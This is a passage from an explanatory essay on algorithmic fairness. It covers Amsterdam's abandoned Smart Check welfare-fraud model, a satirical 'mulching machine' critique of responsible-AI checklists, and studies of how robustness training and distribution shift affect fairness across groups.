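The company behind the mulching machine also does rather well on responsible conduct if that means completing a checklist, since it has an audit, an appeals process, published criteria and a budget for improvements. It fails if responsible conduct means that people foresee, prevent, answer for and remedy harm, because it foresees the deaths and causes them on purpose, and no remedy can restore the victims. The OECD's due diligence steps would also require it to stop, since under them a company should end any harm it causes and treat irreversible harm as especially severe.

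This defence is incomplete because due diligence works only if somebody recognises a harm as a harm. The fictional company describes death as "participation" in a programme that benefits humanity. Real companies rarely go so far, but they decide which effects to count as harms, and an internal process may never address whether the product should exist. Someone needs the authority to ask that question and act on the answer. Kusner and Loftus (2020) make the same point in *The long road to fairer algorithms*. They advise researchers to identify cases where an algorithm is inappropriate, and say that more accurate predictions of crime would leave many of the ethical problems of policing unsolved.

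A sequel by Hong, Eiger and colleagues (2026), including two of the original authors, extends the joke to newer methods. *Slurry-as-a-Service* mocks pluralistic alignment, which trains language models to reflect the differing values of many communities. Its fictional researchers ask each community whom it would like to mulch and measure success by how closely their product's selections match the answers. The error is at most 0.04 for every group in three sample communities. The researchers discard complaints as outliers and replace them with computer-generated survey answers.

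The product's makers also test its robustness by checking whether it refuses forbidden requests and whether users can trick it into granting them, but they admit that their benchmark "does not measure moral correctness". A mulching machine that resists manipulation would be more dependable, but its purpose would be just as harmful. In a serious footnote, Hong and colleagues say that they don't consider all alignment work evil. They object to treating the choice of values as a purely technical problem when this allows a system to do harm.

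### Amsterdam's careful experiment

Amsterdam's welfare department had much better intentions than Logan-Nolan Industries, and it could learn from the example of other Dutch governments. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. That government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes how the city tried to do better.

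The city wanted to replace the first step in checking welfare applications, in which caseworkers read each application and send suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records or visit an applicant's home, but more than half of their investigations find nothing wrong. The city began designing a tool called Smart Check in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more of the applications with serious errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

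Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, including whether the applicant had received benefits before, the value of her assets and how many addresses she had on file. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official Dutch entry for the tool, also lists her income and housing situation. The developers left out sex, age and nationality, along with postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. They used an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose score is roughly the sum of a separate contribution from each input, so that staff could see what raised a score.

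The developers trained the model on the results of 3,400 earlier investigations. This was a weakness from the start, because the data covered only people whom officials had already chosen to investigate. Sennay Ghebreab, whose laboratory at the University of Amsterdam advised the city, warned that historical data could carry over past bias.

The city chose to test fairness by comparing how often the tool wrongly flagged people from different groups, which is close to requiring equal false-positive rates. The first version failed this test in May 2022, even though its inputs left out nationality and sex. Its rate of wrongful flags was almost twice as high for applicants with non-Western nationalities as for those with Western ones, and 14% higher for men than for women.

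The city also applied the test to its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a tool. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency and wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. A model normally learns by reducing its total loss over all cases. With reweighting, it reduces

w₁ × loss₁ + w₂ × loss₂ + ... + wₙ × lossₙ

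where each w is the weight of one past case. The city lowered the weights of applicants with non-Western nationalities whose applications had contained meaningful errors, and raised the weights of Western applicants with such errors. If a case has a weight of one half, for example, missing it costs the model only half as much. The model therefore has less reason to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants as signs of trouble. After this change, it wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. In internal tests it was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

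Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that equal treatment of migrants overall did not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular districts, and that such biases would be hard to detect. This is a serious problem for any test that compares groups, because people can always be divided into more groups than an auditor can check. His objection did not mean that Smart Check was worse than the caseworkers, whose decisions might hide the same kinds of bias.

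The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 people that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. Its criticism persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and leave out age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so subjecting everyone to an algorithm was disproportionate.

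The council's argument is partly statistical. Of 1,600 applications, about 48 would be fraudulent. Even if a tool flagged 160 and caught all 48, 70% of the people it flagged would be innocent of fraud. The city could answer that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which might otherwise leave people in debt. But the council's main objection was about citizens' rights, and better statistics would not have answered it. The city went ahead anyway and didn't tell its elected councillors until the month it had planned to start the pilot.

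During the live pilot, from April to July 2023, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications while an employee also reviewed each one. The tool flagged more people than the caseworkers did, although the city had built it to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. The bias also returned in a new direction:

| Stage | Whom it wrongly flagged more often | How well it found cases |
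|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women | Baseline for comparison |
| First model, May 2022 | Non-Dutch nationals, especially non-Western ones, and men | – |
| Reweighted model, internal tests | Dutch and non-Dutch nationals about equally | 20% more accurate than caseworkers |
| Live pilot, 2023 | Dutch nationals and women | No better than caseworkers |

Lighthouse Reports found that, in the pilot, the tool was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a bias the city had missed. The city said its analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. This partly confirms de Zwart's warning, since a bias test can't detect a difference between groups that nobody thought to compare.

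Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very difficult to justify. Some of the team wanted to continue. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, suggested another 12 months of testing and improvement, though he accepted that the city could not say for certain that the tool did not discriminate. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

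### Did the process fail or work?

On one reading, responsible AI failed in Amsterdam. De Zwart said the city had used every tool the field recommends and had still pursued "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Years of work produced a model that was no better than the people it was supposed to replace. Before the pilot began, the group that represented those affected had asked the city to stop. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, thought the money could have paid for staff to contact people in need. She also worried the many protocols had distracted the city from political questions, such as whether it should profile welfare applicants at all.

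The other reading is that the process worked because the city stopped the tool. The city set conditions for success in advance, tried the tool on a limited number of people while employees checked each application, and dropped it when the results were bad. In response to a public records request, it later gave journalists several versions of the model and the pilot data, so outsiders could confirm what had gone wrong. Few organisations have handled a failed product as well. The governments behind the child benefits scandal did much more damage before anyone stopped them.

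The second reading is more convincing as a judgement of how the city handled the tool. Responsible conduct can't guarantee that an experiment succeeds, and pilots are of little use unless a city is willing to abandon some projects. But the city's treatment of welfare applicants is harder to defend, because it responded much more firmly to bias in the software than to similar bias in its staff. When it dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the tool, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on its employees' biases but has postponed it several times.

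The city's public record of the experiment also lists two advantages that the pilot contradicted. According to the Algorithm Register entry, the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process and identifies suspicious applications better than employees can. The city made these claims before the pilot, and they remained in the entry after its last update in September 2025, next to a note that the tool was out of use.

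None of the four systems met all three standards, and each had a different combination of strengths and failures:

| System | Robustness | Fairness | Responsible conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-care algorithm | No full test, but the same bias appeared in one hospital and in national data | Passed calibration for cost; failed it for illness, with 4.8 conditions against 3.8 at the same score | Mixed: the maker followed a flawed industry standard, then confirmed the problem and helped test a remedy |
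| Facebook job adverts | No direct test, though the pattern appeared in several countries | Failed: Dutch and French bodies found indirect sex discrimination | Failed in the Dutch ruling: Meta did not show that it monitored and countered stereotyping |
| Mulching machine (fictional) | No test in the original; the sequel adds tests against manipulation | Passed a loose form of demographic parity, with rates from 41.2% to 56.9% | Passed a checklist; failed to prevent or remedy deaths that the company intended |
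| Smart Check | Failed: its advantage over caseworkers disappeared in live use | Passed for nationality after reweighting; failed in the pilot for nationality and sex | Largely passed for testing and stopping the tool; weak on the Participation Council's objections and on caseworkers' bias |

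## Does making a model more robust make it fairer?

Making a model more robust can make it fairer, because some definitions of robustness and fairness have the same mathematical form and some training methods improve both. But adversarial training, the usual defence against small malicious changes to a model's inputs, can leave an existing gap between groups almost unchanged, or widen it.

### One formula, two kinds of similarity

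Individual fairness is the requirement from Dwork and colleagues that a system treat similar people similarly. Later researchers often add a constant, L, to the formula:

D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L × d(x, x′)

The difference between the model's outputs for two people, D, may be at most L times the difference between the people, d. If L is 2 and two loan applicants are 0.03 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most six percentage points.

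A local robustness condition looks much the same:

if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ δ

In words, a change no larger than ε may move the output by no more than δ. Any model that meets the fairness condition also meets this one, for the same d, with δ equal to L × ε. *fAux* (2022) describes the two criteria as nearly identical in form but notes that testers use them for different purposes. Robustness tests search for abnormal or malicious inputs that break a model, while fairness tests measure how sensitive the model is to protected traits.

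Robustness and fairness have different purposes because d means something different in each. For robustness, x′ is usually the same person or picture after a change too small to matter, such as a €100 mistake in a recorded income. For fairness, x′ may be someone else who is morally alike for the purpose of the decision but whose data may look very different. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit one, who might have a similar risk of stroke.

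Suppose a lender's model approves only one of two applicants who have the same income, debt and job but speak different languages at home. The model could still pass a robustness test that varies every amount on the form by €100, because that test never changes the language. But if the lender tests fairness with a measure of distance between applicants that ignores language, the distance between these two is zero, and the model fails because it gives them different decisions.

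*Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) uses this connection to train fairer models. It starts from a familiar audit, in which an investigator replaces the names on white applicants' résumés with names more common among African Americans and checks whether a screening system does worse. The paper's method automates the search by looking, for each training case, for a comparable input on which the model performs badly. The total size of the changes is limited, but changes associated with sex or ethnicity count for almost nothing toward the limit. The model then trains on the inputs found, which makes the method a form of adversarial training with a different measure of how large a change is.

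Another borrowed technique is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and records how often the model gives each answer. Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, proved that the right noise makes any model individually fair for a broad family of distance measures. On four real datasets, networks smoothed with one common type of noise were often about as accurate as the originals. But using noise to hide more differences between people makes the answers less useful, and with enough noise everyone gets the same answer.

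A model that gives everyone the same output satisfies both formulas, but it is no use to a lender. Yurochkin and colleagues avoid this solution by comparing outputs with the correct answers instead of only with one another, so their method needs trustworthy records of those answers.

This leaves open which differences between people should count. Yeom and Fredrikson suggest starting with an existing model, calculating the strictest measure of difference under which it is fair, and asking whether people find that measure reasonable. If a lender's model scores applicants by doubling their income and subtracting their debt, the measure is twice the difference in income plus the difference in debt. If the score also depended on the language applicants speak, the measure would count that difference too, and the lender would have to defend it.

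A model that is fair to individuals may still approve one group far more often than another. Dwork and colleagues proved that when L is 1, the largest possible gap in approval rates equals the average distance between members of the two groups when they are paired as closely as possible. An individually fair lender could therefore have a 24-point gap only if this average distance were at least 0.24, which again depends on the choice of d.

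### Training for the worst-served group

A second overlap comes from worst-group training, which replaces the usual goal of a low average loss with

minimise [max L(g), over every group g]

where L(g) is the model's average loss on group g. If the groups are towns, this protects a lender against a change in where its applicants live. If they are ethnic groups, the same calculation protects whichever group the model serves least well.

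Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested distributionally robust training on two image tasks, one where the misleading cue was the background and one where it was gender. In the first, a network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The researchers had placed most waterbirds against water, so only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A network that relied on the background would get those wrong. In the second, a network had to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men, so a network could do well on average by treating a male face as a sign of dark hair.

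| Training method | Birds: average accuracy | Birds: worst group | Hair: average accuracy | Hair: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Worst-group | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Worst-group, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |

Worst-group training alone did not improve hair-colour classification. The network was large enough to fit its training photographs almost perfectly in every group, so the failures appeared only on new photographs and there was no poorly performing group to correct during training. A strong penalty on large parameters kept the network from fitting every training photograph. Combined with worst-group training, the penalty raised accuracy in the worst group from 41.1% to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. With ordinary training,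 the penalty made matters worse, because the network fitted the common cases and got more of the rare ones wrong.

This method requires a record of each training case's group, but the makers of a speech recogniser may not know their users' accents or ethnic origins. For such services, *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) proposes keeping the loss low under every reweighting of the data within a set distance of the original. If the distance is large enough, this limits the loss of every group above a chosen minimum size, whoever its members are. In practice, the training ignores cases with a loss below some threshold and squares the excess for the rest. With a threshold of 1, a case with a loss of 2 counts as 1, and a case with a loss of 3 counts as 4.

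They tested the idea on software that suggests the next word as someone types, trained on tweets by people they estimated to be African American or white. Online workers retyped tweets from one of the two groups and rated the software. In a simulation based on these ratings, median satisfaction for African-American English rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would keep using the software rose from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for standard American English. The workers were assigned a dialect and may not speak it themselves.

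Hashimoto and colleagues warn against using their method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people it protects may not be those who have suffered discrimination. The lender's hardest cases, for instance, might be self-employed people in both groups. The researchers also note that their method conflicts with robustness to corrupted training data. It gives extra weight to strange cases with high losses because they may come from a minority, but a model that must withstand corrupted data should discard such cases because an attacker may have planted them. The researchers leave open whether any method can both protect minorities and withstand corrupted data.

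Worst-group training tries to minimise the error rate of the worst-off group, even if the groups end up with unequal rates. If one model is wrong about 12% of group A and 15% of group B, and another is wrong about 16% of each, the method favours the first because its highest error rate is lower. A rule requiring equal error rates would favour the second, though it is worse for both groups. Hashimoto and colleagues defend worst-group training with John Rawls's principle that a fair arrangement makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. People who accept that principle have more reason to use the method than people who think unequal error rates are wrong in themselves.

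### Cats are not a protected group

Much of the evidence that robustness harms fairness comes from pictures of animals and vehicles. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of pictures in its ten classes. Adversarial training raised the error rate on unaltered pictures much more for some classes than for others:

| Class | Ordinary training, unaltered pictures | Adversarial training, unaltered pictures | Adversarial training, under attack |
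|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% wrong | 34.8% wrong | 82.7% wrong |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The ordinary network got every attacked picture wrong, and the robust network did better on all four classes. But cats, which were already the hardest to recognise, improved the least and also lost the most accuracy on unaltered pictures. The accuracy gap between cats and cars on those pictures grew from 9.5 to 28.7 points.

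Xu and colleagues used a simple mathematical model to show that this need not be just a side effect of lower average accuracy. We can see why in a version with one measurement per picture. Suppose the easy class has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class has a mean of +2 and a standard deviation of 2. The cut-off that minimises errors is about −0.34, which misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class.

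If an attacker can move each picture by 0.5 towards the other class, the best defence is to choose the cut-off as if the classes were centred on −1.5 and +1.5. The shift affects the tightly clustered class more, so the cut-off moves away from it, to about −0.08. On unaltered pictures, the error rate falls to 2.8% for the easy class and rises to 14.9% for the hard class. The average error rate rises only from 8.5% to 8.8%, but the gap between the classes grows from about 7 percentage points to 12.

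*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found similar gaps between classes across many datasets and network designs, and adversarial training seemed to widen them. Giving the weaker classes more weight in training reduced overall accuracy or robustness. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) examined 17 robust CIFAR-10 models and found that "cat" was the weakest class in 76% of them. Models with higher overall robustness also tended to have larger gaps between their strongest and weakest classes. That correlation is hard to interpret, because a model with almost no robustness in any class can't have a large gap.

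Researchers often call these gaps "unfairness", and Xu and colleagues suggest that a robust face identification system might likewise give ethnic communities different levels of safety. It might, but gaps between classes don't show this, because a class is a correct answer, such as "cat" or "would repay", while a protected group is a set of people whose correct answers vary.

The lender's model currently approves 90% of applicants who would repay and refuses 90% of those who would default. Suppose that after adversarial training it approves 95% of the first class and refuses only 70% of the second, in both group A and group B. Accuracy now differs by 25 points between the classes, but the model still satisfies equalised odds because its error rates are the same in both groups. Overall accuracy falls from 90% in both groups to 85% in group A and 77.5% in group B. It falls further in group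 B because a larger share of that group would default. A gap between classes is therefore a reason to check for a gap between groups, but it doesn't show whether one exists.

One study did look at groups of people. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, asked whether some groups are easier to attack than others. They measured how far each input lies from the model's decision boundary, the point at which its answer changes, and calculated for each group

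share protected = members classified correctly and more than τ from the boundary / all members

where τ is the largest change an attacker can make. They illustrate why accuracy doesn't reveal this with two imaginary models that classify everything correctly. With one, an attacker could change the answers for 70% of one group and 30% of the other. With the second model, the figure is 30% for both.

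In networks trained to guess people's ages from photographs, faces labelled "Black" tended to be closer to the decision boundary than other faces, and faces labelled "Asian" tended to be further away. Results for other groups varied with the network. Grouping the same photographs by sex instead of race could make a difference disappear. Nanda and colleagues call guessing age from faces a flawed task and use it only to show that such differences exist.

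The study has three limitations. At least 130 of the 151 groups it examined across five datasets were classes of objects and animals, so the overall counts are weak evidence about people. The distances are also hard to measure. In a simple model where they could be calculated exactly, estimates based on attacks correctly showed whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 of the 151 cases, and estimates based on randomised smoothing did so in only 101. More importantly, the networks had ordinary training, so the study shows that people can be unequally protected from attack, but not whether adversarial training causes or cures the inequality.

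### Robust training and the gap between men and women

In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) tested directly how adversarial training affects a protected group. They used Adult, a dataset of 45,222 records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Sex was not an input to the models. The researchers used it only to check results and, in some runs, to limit the gap between men and women. The attacker could alter six numerical fields, including age and weekly working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations, but could not change categories such as occupation and marital status.

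The table gives averages over three runs for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on everyone else. The approval gap is how much more often the model predicts a high income for men than for women, which would be the gap in loan approvals if a lender approved people based on these predictions.

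| Logistic regression | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with parity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, unaltered data | 76.45% | 74.02% | 69.14% |
| Balanced accuracy, under attack | 64.12% | 71.88% | 67.30% |
| Approval gap, unaltered data | 18.95 points | 18.48 points | 9.13 points |
| Approval gap, under attack | 23.85 points | 19.18 points | 9.17 points |
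| True-positive rate for men, unaltered data | 61.62% | 57.55% | 41.79% |
| True-positive rate for women, unaltered data | 49.41% | 40.22% | 44.77% |

The attack widened the ordinary model's approval gap by 4.9 points, although the attacker was trying only to cause errors. After adversarial training, the attack widened the gap by only 0.7 points, which is a gain in fairness where attacks are expected. But the training barely narrowed the gap on unaltered data, from 18.95 to 18.48 points. It made the model's answers more stable under attack, but those answers already favoured men.

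The model became less fair by the standard of equal opportunity. Among people who actually earned more than $50,000, the gap between men's and women's chances of a correct prediction grew from 12.2 to 17.3 percentage points on unaltered data. Women's chances fell by about nine points and men's by about four. In a small neural network, the gap grew much less, from 8.0 to 8.7 points. These averages are uncertain because the gaps varied by more than four points between runs. But under the strongest attack, the adversarially trained model had the wider gap in all six paired comparisons, three for each type of model.

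To reduce the approval gap, Rivas and Frank added a limit on the difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities. They tried five limits and looked most closely at the middle one, which allows a difference of about 12 points. That limit halved the approval gap on unaltered data, from 18.48 to 9.13 points. Balanced accuracy fell by nearly five points, though under attack it was still higher than with ordinary training.

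Most of the reduction came from predicting a high income for fewer men. The share of men predicted to have a high income fell by 8.4 points, while the share of women rose by only about one. The true-positive rate, which is the share of high earners correctly predicted to be high earners, fell by 15.8 points for men and rose by 4.5 for women. These changes total 20.3 points, more than the original gap of 17.3, so women now had the higher rate.

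The reversal is less surprising given the base rates. The published results imply that about 31% of the men in the data and 11% of the women earned more than $50,000. Suppose a model recognised half of the high earners of each sex and wrongly classified 5% of everyone else as high earners. It would satisfy equalised odds, yet predict a high income for about 19% of men and 10% of women. To close that gap, it would have to recognise a smaller share of high-earning men than of high-earning women, or misclassify a larger share of low-earning women than of low-earning men. With the strictest limit, the average approval gap under attack was 0.25 points, but high-earning women were about 20 points more likely than high-earning men to get a correct prediction. Balanced accuracy was 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

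The study covers one dataset and three runs per setting, which is too few to say which limit causes the reversal. At the middle limit and under the strongest attack, the order reversed in two of the three runs for logistic regression and in all three for the neural network. The attack was also artificial because it could change the number that represents a person's education without changing the matching category, which would be impossible on a consistent form. Rivas and Frank did not test the parity limit with ordinary training, so their results can't separate the accuracy lost by combining fairness with robustness from the accuracy any model would lose under the same limit.

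### When one test can stand in for the other

A robustness test can reveal unfairness when it changes something that also shouldn't matter morally. Suppose the lender's software misreads accented letters, which are common in group B's names, and the errors lower those applicants' scores. Training the model to ignore the spelling of names would make it more robust to typing errors and fairer to group B. Worst-group training can also improve both robustness and fairness if the groups whose sizes may change are the ones that need protection and the records of correct answers are reliable.

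In other cases, a developer needs to measure fairness separately, before and after any change meant to improve robustness. The lender would need to calculate approval rates and both kinds of error for groups A and B, on ordinary applications and on altered ones. If attacks are rare, the ordinary applications matter most because they account for most of the people the model will affect. In Rivas and Frank's experiment, adversarial training would have seemed harmless to women if judged only by the approval gap, and a clear improvement if judged only by how much that gap grew under attack.

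## Does fairness last when conditions change?

A system that passes a fairness test before launch can fail the same test later, as Amsterdam's welfare tool did when it was used on live applications. A fairness result, like an accuracy figure, holds for the conditions in which it was measured. Robustness therefore applies to fairness as well as accuracy, and a system may be more robust in one than in the other.

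### The lender in a recession

Suppose a recession changes the information in the lender's loan applications, but 60% of group A and 30% of group B would still repay. Many people in group B lose permanent jobs and move to a series of short contracts. The model counts the short contracts as a sign of risk, although these people keep up their payments.

| | Group A before | Group A in recession | Group B before | Group B in recession |
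|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 90% | 88% | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Refused, though they would repay | 60 | 72 | 30 | 120 |
| Share of all applicants approved | 58% | 57.6% | 34% | 25% |
| Share of approved who would repay | 93.1% | 91.7% | 79.4% | 72% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 88% | 90% | 81% |

Overall accuracy falls from 90% to 84.5%, so a lender that tolerates a six-point drop would pass its own robustness test. Meanwhile the equal-opportunity gap grows from zero to 28 points, and the lender wrongly refuses four times as many people in group B.

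This is hard to see in the average because people who would repay make up only 30% of group B, and group B is only half of the applicants. An average shows even less about a smaller group. If group B were a tenth of the applicants, overall accuracy would be 87.3%, which looks even less alarming, but the gap would still be 28 points.

A better check looks for the worst fairness gap, rather than the worst loss, across a set of possible conditions:

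max |TPR of group A under Q − TPR of group B under Q|, over every Q in the chosen set

*From Fragile to Certified* (2025) audits group fairness over all data distributions close to the original. Under its assumptions, these distributions keep the original group sizes and base rates, so changes in either would need a separate check. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) defines fairness itself as a kind of stability, and shows that demographic parity, equal opportunity and individual fairness each amount to stability under a particular type of change.

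### Which changes break which criteria

A change in group sizes harms fairness the least. Testers calculate all four criteria within each group, so the gaps stay the same if a new branch brings the lender more group B applicants who resemble the existing ones. But a different mix of applicants within a group can change its results. Suppose the model approves 95% of creditworthy employees in group B and 70% of creditworthy self-employed people. If employees outnumber the self-employed among them by four to one, the group's true-positive rate is 90%. If the numbers are equal, it is 82.5%.

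Changed base rates do more harm. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, analyse the case where base rates change but people who would repay, and people who would default, look the same on paper as before. The true-positive and false-positive rates then stay fixed, and a group with base rate p has

approval rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

If group B's base rate halved from 30% to 15%, the original model would approve 22% of the group instead of 34%, and the share of those loans that are good would fall from 79% to 61%. The gaps in demographic parity and predictive parity would widen, but equalised odds would still hold. Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a model that predicts better than chance can't satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a change, unless the groups' base rates move in exactly the right proportion.

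The formula also works in reverse. If group B's approval rate falls to 22%, a lender can calculate the new base rate as (0.22 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 15%, without waiting years to see who repays. Asiaee and Aryan use estimates of new base rates to choose cut-offs that restore demographic parity. But the calculation is misleading if the model's error rates have changed. In the recession above, group B's approval rate is 25%, and the same calculation gives a base rate of about 19%, when the true figure is still 30%. The lender would conclude that group B had become riskier, when in fact the model had become worse at recognising the group's good borrowers.

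A third possibility is that the application forms look the same as before, but the same answers no longer predict the same chance of repayment. For example, people in a particular industry might have repaid their loans in the past but no longer do. Approval rates can't change, because the model receives the same mix of inputs from each group, so demographic parity still holds, but criteria that depend on who repays may no longer be met.

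| What changes | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity and equalised odds | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sizes of the groups | Holds | Hold | Holds |
| Only base rates; repayers and defaulters look as before | Can break | Hold | Can break |
| Only who repays; each group's forms look as before | Holds | Can break | Can break |
| How repayers or defaulters look on paper | Can break | Can break | Can break |

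People's reactions to a system can cause any of the last three changes. Suppose advisers learn that the model favours applicants who close unused credit cards, and group A has more access to advisers. Group A's scores rise but its members' ability to repay doesn't, so both the approval gap and the gaps in error rates may grow.

Equal opportunity can appear intact even when refusals discourage creditworthy people from applying, because the test doesn't count people who never applied. If 100 of the 300 creditworthy people in group B hear about the refusals and stop applying, the model may still approve 90% of the 200 who remain.

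### Two medical models that travelled badly

Real changes often combine several of these mechanisms. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues studied two examples in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022). In the first, they trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs and basic patient information, using 12,024 cases from 17 American sites. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. On new cases from the same American service, accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, it differed by up to 12.86 points.

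To find the cause, the researchers reweighted the American and Colombian data to match in one respect, then tested whether they still differed in another. For example, they balanced age and sex before comparing how common each disease was. The Colombian patients were older, some diseases were more or less common than among American patients of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed even for the same disease. The data met none of the conditions that would have guaranteed that fairness transferred.

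The second example moved a model between intensive care units within one Boston medical centre. Schrouff and colleagues trained the model on 80% of the data from 17,641 patients in general units. It used the first 24 hours of each patient's stay to predict whether they would stay longer than three days. They then tested it on a separate 10% of that data and on 10,442 patients in two specialised heart units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about seven points in both settings, but patients aged 45 to 64 got worse predictions than others in the general units and better ones in the heart units.

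The researchers then adjusted the predictions to satisfy equalised odds across age groups. In the general units, this reduced the accuracy gap from 7 points to 0.8. In the heart units, the same adjustment increased the accuracy gap to 11.4 points and the equalised-odds gap from 5 points to 16. The adjustment had compensated for the model's errors on patients in the general units, but the model made different errors on heart patients. A hospital that relied on the general-unit result would therefore have widened the gaps among its heart patients. This is one adjustment at one medical centre, so it doesn't show how often such adjustments make gaps wider.

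### Chest X-rays at new hospitals

A larger experiment suggests that the problem is common but not universal. For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston to detect fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart, or no abnormality. They trained some models in the ordinary way and others with methods meant to improve fairness or generalisation, such as giving more weight to rare groups. They mainly measured how much more often a model missed illness in one group than in another, with patients grouped by age, race, sex, or race and sex combined.

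In the Boston data, ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Several correction methods closed the gap with little loss of overall performance.

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five other X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that performed well overall in Boston also performed well elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak. In the remaining eight, fairness in Boston was a reasonable guide to fairness elsewhere. The correlation was close to perfect, at 0.98, for the combination of fluid around the lungs and patient age.

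A simple calculation helps to explain a new gap:

gap at the new site = gap at the old site + (change for women − change for men)

One X-ray model trained in California wrongly classified sick men and sick women as healthy equally often there. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of about three points. Since the error rates were equal in California, a developer could try to find out what had changed in the women's X-rays instead of trying to make the original model fairer.

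Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a model before seeing data from the new hospital. On average, choosing the model whose internal calculations contained the least information about patients' age, race or sex led to smaller fairness gaps elsewhere than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. A training method that removes such information also did well.

### Should a model know who belongs to which group?

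This remedy is risky if developers take it too far. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, point out that a model with no trace of group membership in its internal data must approve every group at the same rate. When base rates differ, this forces it to make mistakes. For any model that satisfies demographic parity,

error rate in group A + error rate in group B ≥ difference in base rates

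Before the recession, the lender's error rates added up to 20 percentage points. Equal approval rates would have raised that total to at least 30, however good the model was.

Parikh and colleagues compared complete removal with a milder version, which removes information about group membership only among people with the same outcome. The milder version allows approval rates to differ between groups but leads to equalised odds. Neither method removed the information perfectly. The table shows results for Dutch, one of five tabular datasets in the study. To exaggerate the difference in base rates, the researchers had deleted half of the positive cases in the group with the lower rate. The ranking score is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

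| | Ordinary training | Complete removal | Removal within each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in approval rates | 30 points | 1 point | 27 points |
| Gap in equalised odds | 5 points | 31 points | 3 points |
| Ranking score | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The milder version also lasted better. In models trained on groups with equal base rates, the approval gap after complete removal grew from 2 points to 19 when the researchers made the rates diverge. With the milder version, the equalised-odds gap stayed between 3 and 5 points, as Asiaee and Aryan's theorem would predict.

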